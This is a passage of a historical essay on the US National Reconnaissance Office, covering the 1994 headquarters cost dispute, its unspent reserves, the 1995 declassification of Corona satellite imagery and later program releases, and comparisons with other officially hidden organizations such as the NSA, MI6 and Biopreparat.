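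Roger Marsh, who managed the project, could not build a permanent headquarters in the usual way. Federal agencies normally build through the General Services Administration, which manages government property, or through the military construction program. Either would have had to identify a tenant, and the NRO did not officially exist. Marsh told the House intelligence committee in 1994 that his planners "just could not figure out a way to do it".

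Rockwell therefore bought 68 acres for the NRO in November 1990, and one of its subsidiaries handled the contracts. The NRO repaid the costs, and Rockwell earned no fee on the construction itself. Rockwell also paid property taxes, which the government would not have owed. The Virginian-Pilot reported that the sign at the main gate had only the company's name.

Marsh's team started with two towers. The NRO added a third in 1991 and a fourth in 1992, when it decided to move everyone, including the Air Force program in California, to the site. The finished complex would have about a million square feet for roughly 2,900 people, about 1,000 of them contractors' employees.

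### What the committees had seen

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), the record of a public hearing on 10 August 1994, contains three prices. In November 1992 NRO officials told the committee's staff that the building would cost $175 per square foot, excluding taxes, utilities, furniture and office supplies. They gave no total, but the staff later calculated one of $186 million, based on 1.06 million square feet. In May or June 1994 the NRO gave the committee's auditors a chart that put the whole project at $347 million. By the day of the press conference the price was $310 million. Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, said he looked forward to hearing how the NRO had saved $37 million in a few days.

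The committee already knew that the NRO was building a headquarters. The hearing record and Moreno's chronology list these steps, among others:

| Date | What officials told Congress |
|---|---|
| November 1988 | Aldridge wrote to six committees about reorganizing the NRO |
| February 1990 | The Secretary of Defense and the DCI sent a plan to bring the headquarters staff together, with the option of moving everyone later |
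| September 1990 | Faga gave notice that the NRO intended to acquire property for a permanent headquarters |
| May 1992 | The NRO answered written questions from the Senate committee |
| October 1992 | The NRO asked to move $22 million into the project for the fourth tower |
| November 1992 | NRO officials described the four towers and the cost per square foot to the Senate committee's staff |

Investigators eventually found 22 letters that Faga had written to the committees about the building. He had expected trouble because he had learned on the House committee's staff that members who could not judge the cost of a satellite all thought they understood real estate.

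The senators' considered complaint was narrower than the headlines about a secret palace. John Warner, the committee's vice chairman, had helped bring the headquarters to his state, Virginia. He said the committee knew about the building but not its scope or cost. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said at the press conference that he had known nothing about the building, but at the hearing two days later he said the committee had approved the land purchase and known the basic design.

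Still, the committee had received the information in small pieces. Its staff searched the transcripts of Faga's closed hearings and found he had never mentioned the complex. During the floor debate that week, a critic of the NRO complained that Robert Gates had raised the project only once, in four lines in 1991, according to the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994).

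The budget did not show the total either. The NRO had put the building in its "base", the part of the request that paid for existing activities. Jimmie Hill, the deputy director, said a "new initiative" had to improve the country's ability to collect intelligence, which an office building would not do. Congress had used the 1994 budget legislation to ask for full details of the base, but the NRO's next request still included the building in the base. Metzenbaum said the NRO had never budgeted for the headquarters separately and had struggled to work out the cost when the auditors asked.

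Jeffrey Harris, the NRO's director for less than three months, admitted that the agency should have presented the costs better but denied that it had hidden them. Faga told the *New York Times* he could easily imagine that senators looking at separate parts of the budget had not recognized the total.

The House intelligence committee took the NRO's side. Representative Larry Combest called the charges of deception "absolutely erroneous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency* (1994). His colleague Norman Dicks thought DeConcini was pursuing a vendetta against James Woolsey, the DCI. But Dicks also said the senators could not have claimed ignorance if the building had been given its own line in the budget.

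### The joint review

Woolsey and John Deutch, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered a joint review by the CIA and the Defense Department, the two organizations that ran the NRO. In November 1994, the reviewers reported that they had found no intent to mislead Congress, but that the NRO had broken the intelligence agencies' budget guidelines by not presenting the building as a new initiative. The NRO had also given answers only to the committee that asked, which left the House and Senate with different information.

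The reviewers judged the construction cost of $153 per square foot reasonable after comparing it with the costs of a new naval intelligence headquarters and nearby commercial buildings. If that rate applied to the whole complex, construction would account for about $160 million, or roughly half of the announced $310 million, so the finding does not show whether the full price was reasonable. The reviewers also wanted at least $8 million cut from the budget for furniture and support equipment.

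They also found that the building had room for another 500 to 1,000 people and said that nobody independent had checked how much space the NRO needed. The Senate committee suspended $50 million of construction money, capped the cost at $310 million and required a separate budget line for any future intelligence building costing more than $750,000. The first staff moved in on 11 January 1996. The NRO has often been short of space since then, according to Moreno, so the extra room may have been less wasteful than it looked.

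### How the unspent money built up

Forward funding is money from one year's budget that an agency keeps for the next. Satellite contracts run for years, but Congress provides money annually and sometimes late. A project with a reserve can keep paying its contractors until the new budget arrives and can cover an unexpected overrun. Senator Arlen Specter explained in a debate recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act of Fiscal Year 1996* (1995) that a reserve of up to one month's spending was normal.

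Suppose a project receives $120 million a year but runs late and spends only $110 million. It now has one month's funding in reserve. If the same thing happens the next year, the reserve grows to two months' funding. Someone who sees only the annual request for $120 million will not notice the reserve, because the request does not show money left over from earlier years.

The NRO had many projects, and Programs A, B and C had separate accounting systems, so the projects' reserves did not appear together in one set of books. Jeffrey Smith, who led the CIA's inquiry into the money, later said the NRO had built up a "rainy day fund" for years. But a senior official told Aviation Week (1996) the agency had not known the money was there. Both statements could be true if managers deliberately kept reserves for their own projects but nobody added them up.

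Specter said his committee had noticed in 1992 that some accounts held unusually large balances, and the NRO had promised to eliminate the excess within four years. It had not done so by September 1995, when newspapers reported on the money. A Senate aide called the money a "pot of gold", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), which traced its discovery to the questions about the headquarters.

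The reported total kept growing. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* put it at between $1 billion and $1.7 billion. In the Senate debate on 29 September, Specter mentioned allegations of more than $1 billion, while Senator Richard Bryan said more than $1.5 billion. In February 1996 Aviation Week's *NRO Chief, Deputy Fired in Agency Shakeup* gave a figure of more than $2 billion. That May the magazine reported that the balance had approached $4 billion in 1995.

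The early figures were probably low because nobody had finished counting, though the sources may have counted different things. The NRO's budget was secret, but press reports in 1992 put it above $5 billion a year. At that rate, a one-month reserve would be a little over $400 million, and $4 billion would cover more than nine months.

Congress reduced the NRO's 1996 appropriation because of the unspent money. The Senate also voted to limit the reserve to one month and to have the inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department examine the NRO's finances.

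### The dismissals and the new accounts

On 26 February 1996, Harris and Hill lost their jobs at the request of Deutch, who had succeeded Woolsey as DCI. In *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*, Lewthwaite linked their removal to allegations of financial mismanagement and also mentioned the dispute over the building.

Harris had been director for only 21 months, and the Senate committee had found the excess balances two years before he arrived. Hill had been a senior NRO official since at least the early 1980s. Keith Hall, who replaced Harris, later said the problem was inherited from the three programs' accounting systems and was not really management's fault.

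Some of the reforms had begun under Harris, who created a central contracts office in late 1994 and a single office for budgets and relations with Congress in October 1995. Hall brought the NRO's finances into one accounting system. The two inspectors general finished a wider examination of the NRO's management in July 1996. According to their *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996), NRO managers responded constructively to the findings.

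By December 2014 the NRO had received a clean audit opinion six years in a row, which Moreno says no other American intelligence agency had done. Most of its work was still secret, so secrecy about its satellites and contracts did not prevent proper accounting.

### How much the secrecy explains

The need to hide the NRO's existence ruled out normal construction procedures. The joint reviewers thought an openly built headquarters might have faced an independent check of its size and turned out smaller. They also thought officials might have put it on a military base that was closing if the project had been declassified earlier. DeConcini told the Senate that no inspector general had supervised the project, which left only the congressional committees to watch it. Moreno's chronology records one exception, a "quick look review" of construction standards that Faga ordered from the NRO's inspector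 general in 1992.

The committees knew about the building despite the secrecy. They had supported the move and approved money for it, and in November 1992 Senate staff had the size and the cost per square foot, from which they could have calculated a rough price. DeConcini admitted that the committee should have asked more questions. Warner conceded only that it could perhaps have been more diligent, and said that senators with a small staff should not have to act as investigators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Get Smarter* accepted that there had been no deliberate concealment from Congress, but argued that the affair had exposed the "profound limitations" of its oversight.

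The unspent money is weaker evidence against secrecy. Congress had appropriated all of it, and Senate overseers found part of the excess in 1992 and gave the NRO years to correct it. Open agencies also accumulate large balances. NASA's main programs had $3.6 billion in carryover funds at the end of fiscal 1995, according to *NASA Budget* (1996), testimony by Congress's auditors at the GAO. That total included money already committed to contracts for work not yet done, so it may not be directly comparable with the NRO's.

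Auditors could at least see NASA's balance and report it publicly. Deutch told Bryan that he had not known the size of the NRO's balance either as Deputy Secretary of Defense or as DCI, two of the jobs with the most authority over the office.

Joseph Charyk's 1961 plan may also have contributed to the weak accounting. It hid the NRO by having it work through its parent organizations, which kept the books. Rivalry among the three programs also kept them separate, so secrecy was probably only part of the cause.

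Both affairs became public after the government acknowledged the NRO in 1992. The acknowledgment made it easier for Congress to act, since the August 1994 hearing on the building was the first public hearing in the NRO's history. But the Cold War had also ended, Congress was looking for savings, and DeConcini was at odds with Woolsey. Any of these could have brought closer scrutiny.

The lack of similar scandals before 1992 is not good evidence that the NRO had managed its money better. When the *Washington Post* reported large cost overruns in 1973, the NRO rejected the claim in a classified file, so the public could not read or check its answer.

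## The release of the Corona photographs, 1995, and what followed

By the summer of 1994, when senators were questioning the NRO about its headquarters, a CIA plan to publish the history of Corona had stalled. The last Corona satellite had flown in 1972. Since then the government had acknowledged its photographic satellites and later the NRO itself, but Corona's existence and its roughly 800,000 pictures were still classified.

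### Two task forces

Officials had considered making Corona public when the program ended. In 1972 the CIA made a film about it, *A Point in Time*, which Richelson says was prepared for possible public release. The CIA also had a Corona camera assembled from leftover hardware. Richard Helms, then the DCI, put it on classified display and hoped it could go to the Smithsonian once the world accepted satellite reconnaissance. McDonald writes in *Opening the Cold War Sky to the Public* that the Smithsonian first asked for the camera in 1973 and was still asking in 1990, but every DCI refused.

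Robert Gates set up a Classification Review Task Force soon after he became Director of Central Intelligence. Kevin Ruffner, a CIA historian who worked on the release, says it was to study whether satellite pictures could be made public (1996, in *Declassification's Great Leap Forward*). McDonald, an NRO officer who also took part, says its main purpose was to get pictures to military users more easily, after General Norman Schwarzkopf complained about their availability in the Gulf War. If McDonald is right, the public release began as a secondary part of an effort to help the armed forces.

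Gates formed a second group, the Environmental Task Force, in the spring of 1992 after talks with Al Gore, then a senator. About 80 environmentalists studied how scientists might use the pictures and concluded in a top secret report that the pictures were an important scientific and historical resource, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

By early 1994 the Classification Review Task Force had recommended releasing all the pictures from Corona and its two related systems, Argon and Lanyard. It found that the pictures posed no threat to national security. The satellites were long obsolete, and commercial satellites were starting to catch up with them.

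### The objections

Meanwhile, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence was planning a public conference on satellite intelligence. Its working group met in July 1993 and expected few problems. It hoped to hold the conference in February 1994.

The task force's recommendation worried other intelligence officials. They asked how the United States should admit that it had photographed friendly countries as well as hostile ones for decades. The satellites had also photographed the United States, which could lead to accusations of domestic spying. Releasing the pictures would also reveal something about the cameras and satellites that took them.

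The hardest question was whether agencies that released pictures and information from the first satellites could still protect material from later ones under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Officials had some reason to worry, because an agency that had called one set of satellite photographs harmless might have to explain to a judge why a similar but newer set was dangerous.

By June 1994 the conference "lay dead in the water", in Ruffner's words. The intelligence agencies' lawyers had advised that only the President, not the DCI, could declassify a satellite system. An Acting Secretary of Defense had declassified the NRO's existence in 1992, but releasing the pictures from its retired satellites required a White House decision.

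James Woolsey, who had succeeded Gates, urged President Clinton to authorize the release. Clinton's staff were already working on a general order to declassify most records after 25 years. Gore, by then Vice President, pressed for a separate order covering only satellite pictures, so that the Corona release would not have to wait for agreement on everything else.

### Executive Order 12951

Clinton signed the declassification order on 22 February 1995. Gore announced it two days later at CIA headquarters, in front of a Corona camera that he symbolically handed over to the Smithsonian. The NRO's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995), a press release dated 24 February, says that Clinton signed the order "today", but the order is dated 22 February and Clinton was in Ottawa on the 24th.

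*Executive Order 12951* (Clinton, 1995) has four sections. The first gave officials 18 months, until August 1996, to transfer the Corona, Argon and Lanyard pictures to the National Archives and send a copy to the U.S. Geological Survey, the government's earth science agency. The pictures were declassified on transfer. This section made no exception for photographs of allies or of the United States.

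McDonald expected the transfer to involve at least 2.1 million feet of film in about 39,000 canisters. The public would be able to search an index on the Internet, look at a small version of each picture to check for clouds, and buy copies for the cost of making them.

The second section kept pictures from every other American spy satellite secret until the Director of Central Intelligence decided otherwise. It required him to set up a program of periodic reviews, in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Defense, with the aim of releasing "as much imagery as possible", and to report to the President on the program every year.

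The order required officials to finish reviewing pictures from "obsolete broad-area film-return systems" within five years, but not to release any by then. The phrase meant Hexagon, Corona's successor, whose name was still classified. The DCI could choose his own timetable for any other satellite he considered obsolete.

The third section of Clinton's order makes it the "comprehensive and exclusive system" for releasing satellite pictures, and the only executive order that applies to them under FOIA's exemption for classified information. That exemption covers material that meets an executive order's criteria for secrecy, which normally include some expected harm from release. The only criterion in Clinton's order is that the picture came from an American spy satellite other than the three named, so a 1975 photograph of a wheat field qualified for secrecy just as one of a missile base did.

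This largely settled the worry about FOIA, because releasing the Corona pictures gave the public no stronger claim to later ones. It also kept satellite pictures out of any general rule for releasing old records. Hernandez reported in *Editor & Publisher* that there was no plan to declassify current pictures automatically after a set number of years. The same section of the order says that nobody can use the order to sue the government, so an outsider could not have enforced the five-year deadline.

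The last section defines "imagery" as the pictures and the satellite position data recorded at the same time. It does not mention reports, contracts, or technical papers about the satellites.

### The papers behind the pictures

The order had declassified the photographs but not the intelligence reports based on them or any other information about the missions. Without a further decision, a historian could have ordered a picture of a Soviet airfield but not read the CIA analysts' reports on it. Ruffner had to deal with this gap almost at once, because he was editing a book of Corona documents for the conference, which was now set for 23 May 1995.

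The DCI had to personally approve the release of any text about Corona, and the CIA had no procedure for reviewing such text. In March an improvised team spent two weeks going through Ruffner's documents line by line. Its members were experienced in declassification but had never released anything about satellites. Some papers contained code words, cover arrangements, financial details or information from spies and intercepted messages. The team also had to watch for material from the U-2, whose photographs were still classified 35 years after the Soviets shot one down. It consulted the State Department, the Air Force and the National Security Agency.

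Ruffner then blacked out the parts that had to stay secret and struck out the old classification markings on about 350 pages. The CIA's general counsel and its science and technology directorate reviewed the whole book. When it went to Admiral William Studeman, the Acting DCI, in late April, officials again asked how it would affect future FOIA requests. Studeman approved it on 7 May, and the CIA handed out 600 copies at the conference 16 days later. The book included Greer's 1973 history of Corona.

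The NRO needed separate approval for its records of how the satellites worked. Jeffrey Harris, its director, asked Studeman for it on 14 April and got it five days later, subject to ten pages of guidelines that included a list of information that was still sensitive. The NRO's review of its Corona, Argon and Lanyard records lasted until November 1997, according to its *Appendix F* (2003), part of a guide for its reviewers. The review ended more than two and a half years after Clinton's order, although nearly everyone involved agreed that the satellites were obsolete.

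The distinction between pictures and papers has lasted. In November 2014 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, let the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite pictures, declassify reports and other products based on them. But FAS's *Streamlining Declassification* reported that Clinton's order still required Clapper himself to decide whether to declassify the original pictures.

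### What scientists wanted from the pictures

The government presented the release mainly as a benefit to environmental science. Landsat, the American civilian program for photographing the earth's surface, began producing pictures in 1972, the year Corona ended. The NRO said the Corona photographs would extend the record back by more than a decade and give scientists a baseline for measuring later changes.

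The photographs were also more detailed than most of what scientists could buy. By McDonald's figures, the best Landsat pictures in 1995 showed objects as small as about 30 meters, those from France's SPOT satellites about 10 meters, and those from Corona's later cameras about 2 meters. A civilian researcher would have found Corona's technology impressive, even though the task force had called it unsophisticated.

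Gore released four sample pictures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cold War Satellite Photos Are Declassified by CIA*, two showed military targets (an airfield in the Soviet far northeast and a bomber base in Kazakhstan), and the others showed the Aral Sea and a volcano on Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula.

McDonald explained how scientists might use the last two. The Aral Sea picture combined 17 Corona photographs and covered an area of about 210 by 230 nautical miles, showing the lake's full extent on 29 August 1962. Scientists could compare it with recent pictures to see how far the water had retreated in 33 years. By some estimates, the lake had lost one and a half times the volume of Lake Erie. The comparison would show the change in the lake's area, but calculating the lost volume would also require depth measurements.

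The volcano picture combined two photographs of Klyuchevskaya, also from 1962. Klyuchevskaya had erupted in November 1994, and McDonald suggested comparing the picture with ones taken after the eruption to study how the volcano had changed.

Other researchers hoped for similar comparisons. Daniel Hillel, a hydrologist at the University of Massachusetts, told the *Los Angeles Times* that global satellite pictures could help show whether the effects of drought were reversible and what had happened to forests, grasslands and dammed rivers. McDonald was more cautious and thought it might take years of analysis to learn how useful the pictures were.

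### Sixteen years to release the next two programs

Corona's successors took much longer to release. Hexagon photographed large areas, as Corona had, and Gambit took detailed pictures of smaller targets. Keith Hall, Harris's successor at the NRO, wanted to release both programs in 1997, including their pictures and technical history. *Declassification of KH-7, and -9 Technology* (1997), a memo to the DCI, says the 50th anniversaries of the CIA and the Air Force motivated the request. The NRO planned to honor the programs' veterans that October and use the material at its Family Day.

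The main obstacle to release was that Gambit's later camera and Hexagon's main camera produced sharper images than any commercial satellite, even after better commercial satellites began flying in 1998. Some officials also objected to releasing any pictures of Israel. In October 1998 the CIA supported releasing everything from Gambit's first camera, although two of its regional divisions disagreed.

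The National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), the forerunner of the NGA, ran the review required by Clinton's order. On 7 January 2000, about six weeks before the five-year deadline, it told the DCI that a committee had found no opposition to the recommended release (NIMA, *Declassification of KH-7 and KH-9 Mapping (Frame) Camera Imagery*, 2000). The remaining approvals came by the end of August, but the agency did not transfer the film to the National Archives until 20 September 2002.

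That release covered the pictures from Gambit's first camera, except those of Israel, and from a lower-resolution Hexagon camera used for making maps. The sharpest pictures from Gambit and Hexagon stayed secret, as did most of the two programs' history.

In April 2010 NRO director Bruce Carlson revived Hall's plan in time for the agency's 50th anniversary. The Acting Director of National Intelligence declassified the names Gambit and Hexagon that July. Carlson protested that the wording seemed to give the Director's office the final say over the NRO's secrets. In September Clapper, the new Director of National Intelligence, agreed to leave future decisions on the details to the NRO.

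Carlson approved the release on 2 June 2011. He declassified the hardware immediately so that staff could move and store it, but he forbade public release before 17 September (NRO, *Decision to Declassify GAMBIT and HEXAGON Programs*, 2011). In a letter to the House intelligence committee, Carlson (2011) wrote that the NRO would continue to protect its international partnerships and anything that revealed facts about later satellites.

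The photographs belonged to a different agency, which was still reviewing them, so the histories that the NRO put on its website in September had most of their pictures blacked out. In December, more than 14 years after Hall's first proposal, the NRO posted versions with significant pictures from both programs.

### How long the other satellites waited

The table gives the time from each program's last launch to the release of its existence or main history.

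| Program | What it collected | Last launch | Release | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | Photographs | May 1972 | February 1995 | 23 |
| Grab | Radar signals | 1962 | 1998 | 36 |
| Gambit | Photographs | 1984 | September 2011 | 27 |
| Hexagon | Photographs | 1986 (failed) | September 2011 | 25 |
| Quill | Radar images | December 1964 | July 2012 | 48 |
| Jumpseat | Radar and other signals | February 1987 | January 2026 | 39 |

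Richelson gives 38 years for Quill, but this appears to be an error in subtraction, since his own dates are 1964 and 2012.

These delays do not seem to depend much on how advanced a satellite was. Quill, which flew only once, had the longest delay. Hexagon was newer and far more capable, but its delay was about half as long. Someone had to want a program released and then get every agency with an interest in it to agree. According to FAS, the NRO said in 2017 that "we do not look proactively for new items to declassify", although it considered releasing whatever came up for review, except satellites that were still operating.

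Anniversaries were often the reason for declassifying a program. In August 1997 the head of the National Security Agency proposed declassifying Poppy, a Navy satellite that detected radar signals. A month later the Naval Research Laboratory asked to release Poppy's predecessor, Grab, for the laboratory's 75th anniversary. Officials doubted that they could get approval for Poppy in time, so they handled the two separately and approved Grab's release by May 1998. Poppy remained classified until 2005, eight years after the first proposal and 28 years after the program ended.

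A FOIA request led to the disclosure of Quill, an experimental satellite that made images with radar, which can work through cloud and darkness. When someone asked for documents about Quill in June 1999, the NRO refused to confirm or deny that it existed. In June 2008 the NRO declassified the general fact that it operated radar satellites, but did not announce this publicly. After another request for Quill documents the following year, the NRO's deputy director was advised that the agency could not legally keep secret the fact that Quill was a radar satellite. The Director of National Intelligence's office declassified that fact in November 2009, and the NRO released the program's history in July 2012.

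This is the best support in the NRO's record for Helms's fear of a slippery slope, since one admission did make a related secret impossible to defend. But the second secret was a 45-year-old experiment, and the NRO kept the details secret for another two and a half years. The release of Corona led to much less than the objectors of 1994 had feared, because the best pictures from the next two programs stayed secret for at least another 16 years.

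Officials released some facts mainly because keeping them secret had become pointless. The NRO began acknowledging its launches in December 1996, when observers could already recognize an NRO launch from its site, its orbit and its classified status. The agency's deputy director told employees that it was acknowledging something "already obvious" to make the security system more credible. In October 2008 the NRO acknowledged its presence at five ground stations, including Pine Gap in Australia and Menwith Hill in Britain, which the press had discussed for years. It kept the stations' histories classified.

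The most recent releases have mostly covered signals satellites. In the summer of 2023 the NRO declassified Parcae, which tracked ships at sea, but two and a half years later it had published no documents or photographs of the hardware, according to The Space Review's *High Jump*. In early 2025 it released much more about a family of suitcase-sized satellites that rode into orbit on larger ones and recorded radar signals. Day (2025), in *Stars in the sky*, says this program began in 1963 and lasted more than 40 years, so the release came at most about 22 years after it ended. The program's managers had named some of the satellites after film actresses, including Ursala, Raquel and Farrah, so the names would not hint at their purpose.

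Jumpseat followed on 28 January 2026. The NRO's director had signed the declassification memo on 4 December, according to The Aviationist's *NRO Officially Declassifies JUMPSEAT First Gen Signals Intelligence Satellites* (2026), or on 5 December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The last satellite was launched in February 1987, according to Wall's *US government declassifies Cold War-era 'JUMPSEAT' spy satellites* (2026). The system stayed in service until 2006, so the 20 years after its shutdown are a fairer measure of the delay than the 39 in the table.

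Outsiders had known about Jumpseat for much longer. In 1970, a year before the first launch, *Aviation Week* reported the satellite's Air Force code number, contractor, rocket, planned orbit and purpose, which was to monitor foreign radars. Its name appeared in print in the 1980s, in Seymour Hersh's book on the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner. The NRO's announcement added photographs of the satellite and confirmed that it had been launched eight times, as independent observers already believed. Canyon, a satellite from the same period that intercepted Soviet telephone and other microwave communications, was still classified when the NRO announced Jumpseat.

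## Other organizations whose existence was hidden

Comparing the NRO with other secret organizations can help show whether its thirty-one years of secrecy were unusual, but governments hid different things. American officials concealed the NRO's name, while the Soviet Union used the name Biopreparat openly and concealed that the organization was developing weapons.

### The Manhattan Project and the NSA

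The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was one of the largest secret organizations in history, but its secrecy lasted only three years. The US Army set it up in August 1942, and roughly 125,000 people worked on it at its peak. Managers told workers only what they needed to know for their jobs, so most did not know what the project was making. American editors, following a voluntary wartime censorship code, agreed not to discuss atomic energy.

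Soviet intelligence found out about the Army's project anyway. In 1941, before the project began, Soviet agents had reported on British research into an atomic bomb. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall later passed on secrets from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. Soviet leaders said nothing in public, presumably to avoid exposing their spies.

President Truman announced the project on 6 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima. He could not have hidden the weapon after using it, and he wanted Japan to expect more attacks. The three years of secrecy are therefore a minimum, since we can't tell how long the secret would have lasted if the government had not revealed it.

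In October 1952, Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) by secret order to take charge of intercepting foreign communications. It had thousands of employees. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency*, the U.S. Government Organization Manual, a public directory of federal agencies, first mentioned the NSA in 1957. This entry was an official acknowledgement, so the agency was officially secret for only about five years.

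*First Time Ever*, another page on the same website, Today in Civil Liberties History, describes General Lew Allen's testimony to a Senate committee on 29 October 1975 as the first public acknowledgement that the agency existed. The 1957 entry contradicts this, as does *No Such Agency*, NSA's account of its own public image, which records that the agency had a Public Affairs Officer by July 1973. Allen's appearance is better described as the first public testimony to Congress by an NSA director.

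The joke that "NSA" stood for "No Such Agency" was really about the agency's silence. Most of its senior officials believed any public discussion of codebreaking would make foreign governments more careful. In 1967 the journalist David Kahn published a long chapter on the agency in *The Codebreakers*. Officials discussed how to limit the damage, decided they could do nothing, and told employees not to comment. Even in the late 1980s, the press office was meant to make reporters go away, "with a smile, if possible".

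The NSA's experience counts against Richard Helms's "slippery slope" argument for keeping the NRO secret. When officials debated that argument in 1974, the NSA had been listed in a public directory for seventeen years and had still kept a low profile. Its worst publicity came from other causes, such as the defection of two employees, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, to the Soviet Union in 1960.

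### MI6

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, usually called MI6, was founded in 1909, though Statewatch's *MI6* gives the year as 1911. The same source calls John Major the first prime minister to admit that the service existed, which he did on 6 May 1992, nearly 83 years after the 1909 founding.

The service had been an open secret for most of that time. In 1932 the novelist Compton Mackenzie published a memoir of his work for it during the First World War, and the government prosecuted him under the Official Secrets Act. German intelligence captured two of its officers in the Netherlands in 1939. Kim Philby, who became one of its senior officers in the 1940s, was a Soviet agent. He fled to Moscow in 1963 and published a memoir in 1968.

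The British government kept up its official denial. TIME called this a "polite pretense" and noted that the British *Who's Who* listed the service's chief, Sir Colin McColl, as a Foreign Office counsellor. Hansard's *secret service* (1992) records that when a member of Parliament asked Major in January 1992 to start answering questions about the secret services, he replied that it remained his normal practice not to comment.

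Less than four months later, Major presented the acknowledgement as part of a wider policy of open government. In *Mr Major's Commons Statement on the Loyal Address* (Major, 1992), he named McColl, described how the government appointed the chief, and promised a law to put the service on a statutory basis. He explained that earlier governments had kept silent because they could reveal information "by what is or is not said", and said he would still refuse to discuss operations. Statewatch reported that the service's welfare officer wrote to former staff, telling them they must continue to say nothing about its organization or their old colleagues.

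In 1992 the British and American governments each acknowledged the existence of an organization but kept its operations secret, and both told staff to stay quiet. Each was also considering legislation that would have been awkward to debate without naming the organization. The two cases are not fully independent, because the end of the Cold War affected both countries and the Americans consulted Britain before announcing the NRO.

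### Biopreparat

Biopreparat was a network of Soviet institutes and factories that made medicines and secretly developed biological weapons. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a top-secret decree ordered its creation in 1971. Officials formally set it up in 1974. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972.

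Estimates of its size differ. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports several thousand scientists and technicians, while others put the whole network at 30,000 to 40,000 people. The higher figure probably includes many who did ordinary civilian work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on biological weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and two ministries. The Defense Ministry ran five more facilities.

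Biopreparat's medical work made its front convincing. Its factories produced real vaccines and antibiotics, and the same kinds of laboratories and fermentation tanks could also be used to make biological weapons. By the late 1980s, its officials were dealing with Western drug companies.

Zilinskas writes that the biological weapons program had a higher classification than even the Soviet nuclear program, because the treaty made it illegal. People needed a special "F clearance" to learn about it, and even Biopreparat's managers did not have access to the highest-level decisions. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same.

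A two-volume American study of Soviet military planning offers some evidence of how well this worked. The researchers interviewed former high-level Soviet planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993, but the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the results. Zilinskas thinks the main reason was extreme compartmentation, which kept most of the General Staff from knowing about the program. Some interviewees may have known about it but chosen not to mention it.

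Western governments learned the scale of the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, who defected during a business trip to Britain. The University of Maryland (2013) gives the usual date for his defection, October 1989, but Zilinskas gives March. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992.

Britain and the United States did not publicize what Pasechnik told them. On 14 May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a private protest, according to the National Security Archive. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents that show Soviet leaders debated how to continue the cover-up. When Western inspectors visited four sites in 1991, they found that staff had cleaned the production tanks and stripped laboratories of equipment.

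President Boris Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that there had been an offensive program and banned further work, according to The Spectator (1993), which published Pasechnik's first interview the following January. Russia had replaced the Soviet Union four months earlier, so Yeltsin was mostly admitting to what a previous government had done.

*Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs, reports that Britain and the United States were still openly challenging Russia about the program in 1993, after his admission. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials claimed that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. Dick Cheney had worried in 1992 that the United States could never take back an acknowledgement of the NRO. Russian officials did try to take back theirs, but other countries still knew what the defectors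 had said.

### A stealth satellite and an underwater office

Misty was a type of American spy satellite designed to be hard to see or to detect by radar. The crew of the space shuttle *Atlantis* released the first one in March 1990. A CIA assessment had concluded that Soviet tracking systems were unlikely to find it, but within about eight months amateur observers were tracking an object that was very probably the satellite. Such observers often use little more than binoculars and a stopwatch, and they compare sightings with observers in other countries.

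Secrecy may have contributed to this failure. The program was so tightly compartmented that its developers did not consult satellite-tracking experts at the Naval Research Laboratory and elsewhere, who might have warned them. After a second Misty was launched in 1999, observers concluded that it had released a decoy to mislead them.

The program stayed hidden longer than the satellite. Jeffrey Richelson described it in a book in 2002, and newspapers reported on it in December 2004, when senators were trying to cancel it. Its estimated cost had risen from $5 billion to more than $9 billion. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the Director of National Intelligence had canceled it, but his spokesman would not comment. The government does not appear to have formally acknowledged the program since.

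The CIA and the Navy modeled the National Underwater Reconnaissance Office (NURO) on the NRO. They created it in 1969 to manage spying by submarine, including taps on Soviet communication cables. The Secretary of the Navy directed it, and his public job provided cover, as the Air Force Under Secretary's did for the NRO. John Warner, who as a senator later questioned the NRO about its headquarters, reportedly held the post from 1972 to 1974. *Blind Man's Bluff*, a 1998 book on submarine espionage by Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew, first made the office's name public.

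The official status of the National Underwater Reconnaissance Office (NURO) is still unclear. In July 2022 the journalist Matthew Phelan asked the Navy for NURO records about unidentified objects. *National Underwater Reconnaissance Office (NURO) records on USO/USP events (U.S. Navy)* (Phelan, 2022) cited Richelson's reference book on American intelligence, not a government statement, as evidence that the office existed. The Navy copied his description into its tracking system and recorded a final response in April 2023, but logging a request does not acknowledge that the office exists. The government seems never to have issued anything like the 1992 notice about the NRO.

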